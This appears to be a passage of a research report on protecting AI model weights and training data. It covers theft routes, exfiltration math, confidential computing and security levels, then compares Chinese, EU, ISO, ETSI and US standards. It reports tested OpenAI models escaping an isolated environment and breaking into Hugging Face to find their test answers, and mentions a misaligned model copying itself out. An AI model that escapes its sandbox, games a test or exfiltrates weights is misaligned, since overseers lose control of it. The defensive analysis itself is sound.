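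The training data and the design are also valuable, but they are harder to guard than the weights. Much of the data comes from public sources, and an engineer can remember a design. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes, and most employees who use them never need to copy them.

A company can't revoke a stolen copy of a model as it can a stolen password. The thief can run the copy on private machines, where the company can't see the requests, ban the user or update the safeguards. The thief can also fine-tune it until it stops refusing harmful requests, search it for training data and give copies to others. Newer models will make the stolen one less useful to a competitor, but any patient records it contains will still be at risk.

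### Nine groups of attack

RAND interviewed 32 experts and studied past attacks on other computer systems. It identified 38 ways to steal weights, in nine groups.

| Group | Examples |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorised code | Exploiting software flaws, including ones the vendor doesn't know about |
| Compromising credentials | Tricking staff into revealing passwords; guessing passwords |
| Undermining the access system | Exploiting a flaw or hidden backdoor in the login software |
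| Bypassing the access system | Finding a less secure copy; exploiting a wrong setting |
| AI-specific attacks | Exploiting flaws in machine learning software; copying through queries |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Wiretaps; reading the signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | Planting a device; breaking into a data centre |
| Supply chain | Tampering with equipment or software before delivery |
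| Human intelligence | Bribery; extortion; getting an agent hired |

Attackers have already used most of these methods against real systems, and some are cheap. RAND mentions a $180 USB cable that can give an attacker full remote control of a device. A strong defence against one group of methods does not make up for a weak defence against another, because a bribed administrator does not need to exploit a software flaw.

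### Five attackers and five security levels

RAND also defined five classes of attacker, each with a matching security level (SL). The table combines the measures from the 2024 study with the budgets reprinted in RAND's follow-up, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). Each level includes the measures of all lower levels.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Some measures the level adds |
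|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | Multifactor login; access logs |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights only on servers; managed encryption keys; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but more access | Restricted ways of using the weights; approval by several people; two independent layers of security |
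| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, $10 million | Hardware limits on output; confidential computing; four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; eight layers |

RAND defines SL1 to SL4 as systems that can "likely" stop the attackers in question, but SL5 only as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most of them. RAND also says that its lists of measures are not a complete standard, so a company that has adopted every measure for a level has not proved that it can stop the attackers at that level.

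The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and disagreed most about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), published in March, is a first draft of requirements for the highest security level, SL5. The task force behind it wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to switch to it within six months of deciding to. The draft concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, such as shielded buildings and new chip features. The threats it considers include a misaligned model trying to copy itself out, but it leaves all measures specific to that threat for later versions.

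Brass-Gershovich and colleagues apply the five levels to research ideas, which are even harder to protect than weights. An employee can give away a new training method in a short conversation, and no limit on network traffic would prevent that.

### Known leaks and thefts

RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. In February 2023, Meta began offering its LLaMA models to approved researchers. Within about a week, someone posted the weights online for anyone to download. The largest version had 65 billion parameters, which take up about 130 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on an ordinary hard disk.

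In the other case, the chief executive of the French company Mistral confirmed in January 2024 that an employee of an early customer had leaked a compressed version of an older model. The file carried a watermark, but other people still used it. Stronger security inside the developer's buildings would have made little difference in either case.

The best-documented theft from an AI company was of information about its supercomputing technology, not model weights. Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, its network cards and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Ding was setting up an AI company in China,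 and told investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because the evidence did not show Ding "knew or intended" at the time to benefit the Chinese government, according to the ruling quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months minus one day in prison, as NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports.

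According to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, the judge considered the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", although at sentencing the same judge called it systematic and brazen. If the first description is fair, the case is more worrying for defenders, because the copying still went on for about a year at one of the world's largest technology companies. Ding's 2,000 pages would be perhaps six megabytes as plain text, so a traffic limit designed to protect terabytes of weights would not have stopped them.

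No theft of a leading developer's weights appears to have become public in 2026. The closest reported incident was in April, when, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview model through a contractor's access. Using a model without permission is different from copying it, because Anthropic could cut off the group's access, whereas Meta could not cut off access to LLaMA once it was on the internet.

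The absence of known cases is weak evidence that thefts are rare. A thief copies the model, so the owner finds nothing missing. RAND notes that most long-running intrusions by advanced attackers go undiscovered for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the most sophisticated state attacks they knew of had never become public. A victim may also keep quiet to avoid alarming customers and investors.

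### Fewer people and fewer copies

Companies can reduce the risk from insiders by giving fewer people access to the weights. This also helps against hackers, who often pose as employees. Some of RAND's experts insisted that the number of people with access must fall to the low tens, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable.

Companies can avoid part of this conflict by letting employees use a model without giving them access to its file. At the email provider, for example, engineers could test the spam filter through an internal program that accepts messages and returns verdicts but has no command for exporting the weights. RAND's SL3 calls for such interfaces. Some research, such as studying a model's internal activity, needs closer access. The program then has to offer more functions, and each one gives an attacker something else to exploit.

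A company can require two people to approve its most sensitive actions. An attacker who has stolen one administrator's password then has to deceive or compromise a second person. The control fails if colleagues approve each other's requests without reading them, or if an intruder takes over the system that records the approvals. The SL5 draft also requires two people to be present in the rooms that hold the most sensitive equipment.

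Each extra copy of the weights gives a thief another target. RAND therefore treats keeping the weights on a few monitored systems as a precondition for many other controls. But a popular chatbot has to run on thousands of chips, often in several data centres, and some customers want a copy on their own premises. A company has to protect backups, test versions and customers' copies as carefully as the main file, because a thief will look for the least protected copy.

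### Encryption while the model is running

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit. To run the model, though, a chip needs the real numbers, and an intruder who controls the machine at that moment may be able to read them from its memory. Confidential computing tries to close this gap with protections built into the hardware. A typical system works like this:

1. The company stores the weights in encrypted form and keeps the key on a separate server.
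2. Before loading the model, the chip sends that server a report on its hardware and software, signed with a secret built into the chip.
3. The server checks the report and releases the key only to a genuine chip running approved code.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in memory that the rest of the machine cannot read, and encrypts sensitive data again before sending it out.

RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was the right next step for protecting weights, although the technology was not ready for production in mid-2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, memory protection and code verification depend partly on the computer's main processor, and commercial chipmakers do not claim that their chips can withstand physical attacks. Current systems also can't stop an attacker from combining several approved operations to leak the weights.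 AI companies can't fix most of these problems themselves, and chip designers need years to add new security features.

### Limits on outgoing traffic

A company can also take advantage of the sheer size of the file. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, and the hardware lets only one megabyte a second leave the building. Copying the weights out would take

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 1,000,000 bytes per second = 1,000,000 seconds

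or about eleven and a half days. Over a fast connection of 10 gigabits a second, it would take less than 14 minutes. The limit works no matter how the intruder got in. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) puts the principle, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over its network.

But a thief can shrink the file first. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that attackers could compress weights 16 to 100 times with little loss. Developers compress models too, but they need the result to run quickly, whereas a thief can repair a damaged copy later with more training. The researchers compressed a model with 1.5 billion parameters about 16-fold and repaired it with a billion tokens of training, roughly 0.01% of what its makers had used. Its accuracy on a standard knowledge test fell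 by 1.6%.

With 16-fold compression, the eleven and a half days shrink to about 17 hours, and with 100-fold compression, to less than three hours. The 100-fold figure is less certain because it is based on how closely the compressed weights of a 70-billion-parameter model matched the originals, and the researchers did not show that a model compressed that far could be repaired. A company should still base its limit on the smallest useful copy of its model rather than the size of the file on its disks.

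An intruder who wants to avoid notice can hide pieces of the weights in the model's ordinary answers and collect them through fake customer accounts. Brown and colleagues model this attack. If M is the size of the weights, c the compression factor, E the data each account receives per day, N the number of fake accounts and s the share of each answer that can carry hidden data, the theft takes

T = M / (c · E · N · s)

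days. If the company has a probability p of noticing the attack on any given day, the thief succeeds with probability (1 − p)ᵀ.

Suppose a thief has 10,000 accounts, can use a tenth of each answer to carry stolen data, and faces a 2% chance of discovery per day. If each account receives half an hour of speech a day, or about 30 megabytes, the thief can take 30 gigabytes a day. Stealing a terabyte of uncompressed weights would take 33 days, with a 51% chance of finishing unnoticed. With 16-fold compression, the theft would take two days and the chance would rise to 96%. If the service sends only text, at ten pages or about 30 kilobytes per account per day, even the compressed copy would take more than five years. A text service can therefore set a much stricter limit on how much data it sends than a service that produces speech or video.

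The experts RAND consulted argued heatedly about these limits. Some considered them extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate customers, while others thought them ineffective and very disruptive. Later research has looked for ways to reduce the disruption. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* proposes that the most capable model send only very short answers to a weaker model, which would then write the full text for the user. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) instead checks the model's outputs, which leaves less room for hidden data. It aims to make a covert theft take days or years rather than minutes or hours.

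The SL5 draft would enforce the traffic limit in hardware, so that an intruder could not switch it off with software. The limit could make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres, because the sites must exchange enormous amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues suggest carrying encrypted disks between sites instead, and list the problem as an open question. A traffic limit would not stop an employee from walking out with a disk, so a company also needs guards, searches and locked equipment.

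If these defences fail, a watermark hidden in the weights can help to show where a stolen copy came from. Brown and colleagues found that this method needs few resources and is fairly robust. Like the mark in Mistral's leaked file, a watermark helps with an investigation but cannot undo the theft.

### What the companies claim

Anthropic has given one of the more specific public accounts of how it protects its model weights. In May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4, it activated safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3). It announced more than 100 security controls, including approval by two people for access to weights, restrictions on the software that employees' computers can run, and early limits on outgoing network traffic. It designed the controls mainly to stop sophisticated attackers outside government. Its policy excluded sophisticated insiders and state programmes that specifically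 target the company. Anthropic therefore promised less under ASL-3 than RAND's SL3 calls for, despite the similar name. SL3 is supposed to stop insiders as senior as a leading member of the research team.

Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends protection roughly between RAND's SL2 and SL4, depending on how dangerous a model's abilities are, but it doesn't show what the company has in place. OpenAI's framework describes general security practices without tying them to RAND's levels, so outsiders can't easily tell which attackers OpenAI expects to stop.

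Outside estimates are not much more precise. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading companies at about SL3. In the talk *Security*, the head of the SL5 task force guessed that most were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. Neither estimate is based on a published audit. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) expect security to stay uneven across the industry if it depends on voluntary measures.

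An incident in July 2026 is a reason to be cautious about general assurances. ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’* reports that OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of several models in what it called a "highly isolated environment", where the only permitted connection was to an internal service for installing software packages. The models found a previously unknown flaw in that service, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for the answers to their test. The models were not trying to steal weights, and a test environment differs from a system that stores them. But the escape shows that one narrow connection can be enough to defeat network isolation, and that the attacker may already be inside the network. OpenAI has since promised stricter controls on such tests.

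### Weights that anyone can download

Some developers publish their weights on purpose. In a July 2026 letter, more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, urged policymakers not to ban the practice, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. The companies argued that open models help defenders find and fix security flaws. But users can remove the safeguards, as a thief could with stolen weights. RAND points out that guarding particular copies of a model has no value once the model is public, so a developer has to weigh the risks before releasing it.

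The integrity of the file still matters, because an attacker could replace a popular model with a version that contains a backdoor. The break-in at Hugging Face exposed users' credentials, and anyone who obtained a publisher's credentials might be able to upload a tampered file under that publisher's name. Developers can guard against this by signing each release, as with datasets, so that users can check the signature before running the model. A valid signature can't rule out poison in the developer's own training data.

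Secrecy matters again when a company adds private data to an open model. If the email provider downloads an open model and fine-tunes it on customers' messages, the new weights may contain the clinic's letter, so they need the same protection as the mail, even though the original weights are public.

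## Which standards and laws cover these attacks, and whom do they bind?

Few binding rules name data poisoning, reverse attacks or model theft. The clearest is in the EU's AI Act, which requires protection against all three in "high-risk" systems, but in July 2026 the EU postponed that duty until December 2027 at the earliest. California already has a law on protecting model weights, though it applies only to the largest developers and lets them choose their own level of security. Most of the other documents are voluntary, but a company that wants to offer a public chatbot in China has good reason to follow the "recommended" standards there, because regulators use them when deciding whether to register the chatbot.

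### Chinese standards since 2019

After the 2019 white paper, TC260 began work on a standard for the security of machine-learning algorithms. *Security specification and assessment methods for machine learning algorithms* (Shangguan, Hu and colleagues, 2021), a draft completed in July 2021, contained guidelines for developers and procedures for assessing how vulnerable an algorithm is to cyberattacks. The drafting organisations included Tsinghua University, Baidu, Huawei and Alibaba, which had also helped to compile the white paper. China published the final version as GB/T 42888 in August 2023, and it took effect on 1 March 2024, more than four years after it was proposed.

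"GB" stands for "national standard", and the "T" means that the standard is recommended, not mandatory.

Three more recommended standards for generative AI took effect on 1 November 2025. GB/T 45652 covers pretraining and fine-tuning data, GB/T 45674 covers data labelling, and GB/T 45654 covers services that companies offer to the public. GB/T 45654 has the most practical effect. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a translation of the standard by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, shows that the drafters meant it to support registration, testing and evaluation. They aimed it mainly at services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, a description that fits most general chatbots.

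Under rules in force since August 2023, a company must complete a security assessment and register with the authorities before it offers such a service to the public in mainland China. A company could try to show in some other way that its chatbot is safe, but the officials reviewing the application will probably compare it with the standard. If a company breaks the rules, regulators can order it to fix the problem or suspend the service. A company that uses a model only internally doesn't need to register, so the standard remains voluntary for it.

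CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter measures, because Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and replace their models quickly. An assessment of the version a company registered provides little information about poison in the next version's training data.

The standard's focus also differs from that of TC260's original proposal. CSET's translators rendered 安全 as "safety" in most places because the drafters were concerned more with accidents and unforeseen problems than with deliberate sabotage. Much of the detail added to the final version deals with keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data. That helps against reverse attacks but does little to stop poisoning.

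China's amended Cybersecurity Law, which took effect on 1 January 2026, mentions AI for the first time. It commits the state to monitoring AI risks and strengthening supervision, but gives companies no specific duty to prevent these attacks.

### International guidance

ISO/IEC 27090, *Addressing security threats and compromises to AI systems* (2026), came out on 14 October, four years after work on it began. It is for organisations of any size that develop or use AI. According to a summary by the consultancy IsecT, *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), the standard covers at least a dozen threats, including data and model poisoning, membership inference, model inversion and model stealing, with about a page of advice on each. An annex maps the attacks to the life cycle of an AI system, which is close to what TC260 asked for in 2019.

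ISO/IEC 27090 is guidance and sets no requirements, so an auditor can't certify that a company conforms to it. A customer could still write some of its advice into a contract. IsecT criticises the standard for largely ignoring accidents and threats from insiders. The neglect of insiders is serious because labellers and employees can easily poison training data.

Its companion, ISO/IEC 27091, *Artificial Intelligence — Privacy protection* (2026), offers guidance on privacy risks throughout the life cycle of an AI system, and these risks include reverse attacks on personal data. The document reached the final-draft stage in July 2026 and was still awaiting formal approval in October.

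### ETSI's baseline standard

ETSI, one of Europe's three official standards organisations, adopted EN 304 223, *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems*, on 8 December 2025. The standard applies to all kinds of AI, including generative AI, but not to systems that academics build only for research and never deploy. It defines data poisoning and model inversion. Its definition of model inversion is broader than usual and covers any attempt to infer sensitive information about the training data from a model's outputs, which would often include membership inference.

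National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt EN 304 223 and withdraw any national standard that conflicted with it. The deadline didn't bind companies, which can choose whether to follow the standard. But because EN 304 223 contains requirements, a customer can make conformity a condition of a contract. That would be difficult with guidance such as ISO/IEC 27090.

The standard is based partly on the British government's voluntary code of practice on AI cybersecurity. The government plans to update the code to match the standard, according to techUK's *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*.

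EN 304 223 is a European standard on AI security, but it is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Following it may make it easier for a company to meet the Act's cybersecurity rules, but regulators don't have to presume that the company has met them.

### The AI Act's duty for high-risk systems

Article 15(5) of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist outsiders' attempts to alter their use, outputs or performance. The companies that provide these systems must, where appropriate, take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. The Act also applies to companies based outside the EU if they sell these systems in the EU.

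The Act requires companies to take suitable measures, but a company doesn't necessarily break the law if a poisoning attack succeeds despite them. Doing nothing can break the law even if nobody attacks. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for small firms.

The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment that entered into force six days earlier postponed them. Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates:

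| Type of high-risk system | Examples | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone systems for sensitive uses | Recruitment, credit assessment, education, law enforcement, critical infrastructure | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products that already fall under EU safety law | Medical devices, machinery, toys | 2 August 2028 |

The EU made the change because technical standards were late and some countries had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules, as Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Defer And Clarify Obligations* (2026) explains.

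If a system is already in service when the duties begin, the Act will cover it only if its design changes significantly after that date, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026). For example, if a company starts selling recruitment software with an undiscovered backdoor in 2026 and never significantly changes the design, Article 15(5) may never apply to that software.

National law can add its own penalties. In Italy, failing to adopt required technical safeguards or human oversight for high-risk AI can be a crime as of 30 September 2026, according to Mondaq's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026).

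### The draft standard behind Article 15(5)

Article 15(5) leaves the technical details to a harmonised standard. The European Commission requested standards for the Act on ten topics, including cybersecurity, according to its *General FAQ*. The work went to CEN and CENELEC, Europe's other two official standards organisations. Their draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), is numbered prEN 18282 and carries a warning that it may not yet be called a European Standard.

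CEN-CENELEC opened the draft to public comment from 15 May to 14 July 2026, but does not appear to have announced the result. In June, a catalogue entry for the draft gave 12 January 2027 as the expected publication date.

To save time, CEN and CENELEC have agreed to skip the usual final vote on AI Act standards that receive enough support at the comment stage. Under this temporary rule, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025), they deal with the comments in the next version. If an expert pointed out a loophole in prEN 18282 last summer, the first edition could therefore still contain it.

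After the standard is published, the Commission still has to cite it in the EU's Official Journal before it has legal effect under the Act. Regulators will then presume that a company following the standard meets the legal requirements it covers. A company can choose not to follow it, but then has to show compliance another way.

The Commission cited EN 18286, the first harmonised standard for the AI Act, on 14 October 2026, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap IT Law Matters Around The Globe* (2026). The standard covers quality management, and the presumption of conformity applies only to Article 17, according to Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026). A company can't use it to show that a system resists poisoning. EN 18286 was cited just under a year after public comment on it began. At the same pace, prEN 18282 would be ready in about April 2027, about seven months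 before the first high-risk duties apply. prEN 18284, on the quality and governance of datasets, was also still in development in July, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg.

prEN 18282 defines membership inference, model inversion and model extraction as confidentiality attacks, and its definition of data poisoning includes false documents that a chatbot retrieves while answering. These definitions show how its drafters read the Act.

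But the draft standard, prEN 18282, excludes conventional cybersecurity. It covers theft by rebuilding a model from its answers, but CEN-CENELEC mostly leaves theft by breaking into a server and copying the weights to existing security standards. A company that follows prEN 18282 alone could therefore still leave its weights badly protected.

### The EU's rules for the largest models

Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to provide adequate cybersecurity protection for the models and their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. This duty has applied since August 2025, and the July 2026 amendment did not postpone it. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

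Article 55 doesn't name poisoning, reverse attacks or theft, but a voluntary Code of Practice from July 2025 adds detail. The Code's security commitments deal mainly with unauthorised access to models and theft of their weights. Signing it is a recognised way for a developer to show compliance until a harmonised standard exists. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were among the companies that signed, while Meta refused. A company that refuses is still bound by Article 55 and has to convince the Commission that its protection is adequate.

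The Code exempts a model from its security commitment if anyone can already download a more capable one. This is sensible if the only concern is that thieves might misuse the model's abilities, but a less capable model could still contain private records from its training data that no public model has.

### American guidance and control overlays

The US federal documents on these attacks are largely advisory. The NIST taxonomy includes all three threats but creates no legal duties. In May 2025, the NSA and its partners published data security guidance that covers poisoned data and insiders. It is addressed to federal agencies, defence contractors and operators of critical infrastructure, among others, but doesn't oblige them to follow it.

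NIST is also preparing "control overlays" that adapt SP 800-53, a large catalogue of security measures, to AI systems. The overlays will cover training data, test data and model weights, and draw on the attack taxonomy. One, for developers of AI models, would match the catalogue's measures to the files that matter most for a model's security. The project recently changed its name to Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems, because the US administration now calls AI "super intelligence".

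Federal agencies must already use SP 800-53 to protect their systems, so an overlay could influence what they ask of suppliers. NIST describes the overlays as suggestions for everyone else, who can adopt as many or as few as they like. NIST had hoped to publish the first public draft early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, but its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), from January, was still an annotated outline for discussion. The outline dealt with predictive models, such as spam filters.

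In October 2026, NIST, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA added ten voluntary practices for responding to AI incidents, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin. The practices deal with AI agents that, during training or testing, take significant actions nobody told them to take, and so have little to do with outsiders who poison data or copy models.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each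 violation.

SB 53 doesn't set a minimum level of security. A developer that openly promises to stop only amateur hackers, and does so, could comply more easily than one that promises protection against foreign governments and falls short. This gives developers a reason to promise less, although customers and investors can compare the promises in the published frameworks.

The law also doesn't directly require checks for poisoned training data or leaked records. Its rule on weights doesn't cover distillation, because distillation doesn't copy them. Even when weights are stolen, developers must report the theft to the state as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury.

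### The White House accord

AI companies made further promises in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which they signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

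Those standards may cover data and weights, but this will be unclear until they are published. The accord is voluntary, so a company that breaks its promise risks political pressure and bad publicity more than a fine. It could still be liable under consumer-protection or securities law for a false public statement about its security.

### How the documents compare

The table shows the position in early December 2026. "Nobody" means that the document itself creates no legal duty, though a contract still could.

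| Document | Threats named or covered | Who must comply | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB/T 42888 (China) | Attacks on machine-learning algorithms | Nobody | No direct penalty |
| GB/T 45652, 45674 and 45654 (China) | Risks in training data, labelling and services | Nobody on paper; in practice, public services that must register | Possible trouble with registration |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Poisoning, reverse attacks, model theft | Nobody | No penalty |
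| ISO/IEC 27091 (final draft in October) | Privacy risks | Nobody | No penalty |
| ETSI EN 304 223 | Data poisoning, model inversion and others | Nobody | No penalty |
| AI Act, Article 15(5) | Data and model poisoning, confidentiality attacks | Providers of high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| prEN 18282 (draft) | The same threats as Article 15(5) | Nobody | Once cited, no presumption of compliance |
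| AI Act, Article 55 | Cybersecurity in general | Developers of models with systemic risk | Fine of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU Code of Practice | Mainly theft of weights | Companies that sign it | Harder to show compliance with Article 55 |
| NIST taxonomy and planned overlays | All three threats | Nobody | No penalty |
| NSA and partners' data guidance | Poisoned data, insiders | Nobody | No penalty |
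| SB 53 (California) | Theft of and tampering with unreleased weights | Large frontier developers | Up to $1 million per violation |
| White House accord | Not yet clear | Six companies, voluntarily | No set penalty |

None of these documents requires the email provider to protect its spam filter. Spam filtering is not on the AI Act's high-risk list, the filter doesn't generate text, and it is far too small to fall under Article 55 or SB 53. A provider that ignored poisoning might still lose customers as more spam got through.

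The clinic's letter has stronger protection because it contains personal data. If the provider has customers in the EU, the GDPR already requires it to secure their mail and any model from which someone could recover that mail. The GDPR also covers poisoning that corrupts personal data, but a spammer's made-up invoices may not contain any.

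## What do the standards require at each stage of the data life cycle?

The standards mainly require developers to keep records, control access and prepare for attacks. They more often recommend than require finding poisoned data or testing whether a model leaks. A company can meet every mandatory provision in EN 304 223, Europe's baseline standard, without trying to extract a training record from its own model.

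Suppose the email provider decides to follow these documents voluntarily. ETSI divides EN 304 223 into five phases, from design to end of life. Its provisions are mainly for developers, the operators who run a system, and "data custodians", who control access to the data and maintain its integrity. The provider has all three roles. The Chinese standards cover only generative AI, so suppose the provider also trains a chatbot to draft replies for customers. Two 2025 standards from the Standardization Administration of China apply to the chatbot's data. GB/T 45652, *Security specification for generative artificial intelligence pre-training and fine-tuning data*, covers the training data, and GB/T 45674, *Generative artificial intelligence data annotation security specification*, covers labelling. GB/T 45654 covers the service as a whole. The data security guidance from the NSA and its partners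 contains only recommendations.

EN 304 223 requires developers and operators to design AI systems to withstand "adversarial AI attacks" at every stage, but it doesn't specify how much resistance is enough. The standard defines data poisoning as an adversarial attack but model inversion as a privacy attack, so read literally, the requirement covers poisoning but not reverse attacks. Developers and operators must also analyse the threats to their systems. The standard only recommends that this analysis include attacks such as data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference, and it doesn't list model theft among its examples.

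### Collection

EN 304 223 requires developers to document how they obtained public training data, where it came from and how the model uses it. ETSI explains that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all". The standard recommends, but does not require, that the record include the address of each page and the date and time of collection.

Those details matter when a domain changes owners. Suppose an attacker buys an expired domain in March and replaces its pictures. A developer who recorded the address but not the date can't tell whether it downloaded the originals or the replacements. A developer who wrote only "public web pages, collected by our crawler" might claim to meet the requirement, but couldn't check whether its data included that domain.

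GB/T 45652 is stricter about sources. Developers shall record the address of any website they collect data from. For data from another organisation, they shall record the dataset's name and source, and keep the contract or licence. For data from users, they need a record of the user's authorisation and an identifier for the user. If the provider later finds that a spammer ran 300 accounts, it can use those identifiers to remove everything the accounts contributed. The same records link named users to the training data, so the provider has to protect these records too.

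GB/T 45652 does not require a date for web pages. GB/T 45654 requires "collection records" for data that a company gathers itself, and its assessment annex gives timestamps as an example (in CSET's translation). So a developer who follows both standards would probably record the time.

The Chinese data standard also requires several sources for each type of data, such as text in one language, and each source must supply at least 1% of that type. This minimum could exclude a small malicious website if developers counted each domain as a source. But GB/T 45654 also counts a whole open dataset as one source, so poisoned pages inside a large web archive would pass. Developers are likely to count datasets, because counting domains would limit them to 100 websites for each type of data. Both standards also exclude sources in which more than 5% of the content is illegal or harmful, but a poisoned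 document can be legal.

Neither EN 304 223 nor the Chinese standards require developers to check that a downloaded file hasn't changed since the dataset's maintainer saw it. The NSA and its partners recommend checking each file's hash and discarding any file whose hash doesn't match. Web crawls have no original version to compare with, so the agencies suggest checking whether sites agree. For example, a developer could accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many websites, which would be harder for an attacker to arrange. This would also discard a lot of good material that exists in only one place. The agencies advise organisations that lack the resources to check web-crawled data not to use it until there are better ways of establishing trust, but few small developers could follow that advice and still train a language model.

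GB/T 45652 requires consent or another legal basis for collecting personal information, and separate consent for sensitive information. This may reduce the amount of personal data in a model, but consent doesn't make a customer's data any harder to expose. EN 304 223 requires data custodians to ensure that a system's intended use suits the sensitivity of its training data. The email provider might conclude that a chatbot open to everyone should not be trained on mail to clinics. That would protect the clinic's letter completely, but the standard leaves the decision to the provider.

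GB/T 45652 also has a rule relevant to distillation, which requires developers who fine-tune on text from another generative AI service to record the service's provider, the version and the time. A company that trained on Claude's answers and followed the standard would therefore have evidence that it did so. The standard treats distillation data as an ordinary kind of fine-tuning data. It forbids collecting data that others have clearly said may not be collected, but it is unclear whether this covers a model's outputs when the owner's terms restrict their use. GB/T 45654's examples of such refusals are websites that block crawlers and people who decline to share personal information.

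### Preparation and labelling

EN 304 223 requires developers, operators and data custodians to apply "checks and sanitisation" to data, and to repeat them when they revise a model in response to user feedback. ETSI defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating data to remove errors, inconsistencies and malicious content. The standard doesn't specify a method, so a filter for abusive language might meet the requirement, although it would miss nearly all the poisoned data described earlier.

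GB/T 45652 says developers *shall* filter all their training data for illegal and harmful material, but only that they *should* look for poisoned data and repair or remove it, so a developer may choose not to look at all. The standard does describe what to look for, including large numbers of wrong labels that reduce a model's overall performance and smaller numbers of examples with a particular feature that cause errors on particular inputs. It may only recommend this check because no reliable detector exists. The NSA and its partners say that for web-scale data, it is "currently impractical to prescribe precise methods" of filtering.

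The Chinese standard is stricter about fine-tuning data for specialised fields, where it requires developers to find and deal with false, misleading, invented or altered content. This rule would apply if a hospital fine-tuned a chatbot on a collection that included the fabricated study about skull surgery without anaesthesia. The researchers put that study into general pretraining data, for which GB/T 45652 requires only an unspecified assessment of "authenticity".

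Personal information gets similar treatment. Developers must build a classifier that recognises private and sensitive information in text, but they are only advised to remove identifying details. A developer that finds a customer's phone number could therefore leave it in the pretraining data if there is a legal basis for using it. The NSA guidance recommends masking, which replaces real details with realistic but false ones. It also recommends deduplication, mainly because duplicates make models less accurate. Deduplication is one of the easiest protections against memorisation to apply, yet neither EN 304 223 nor the Chinese standards mention it.

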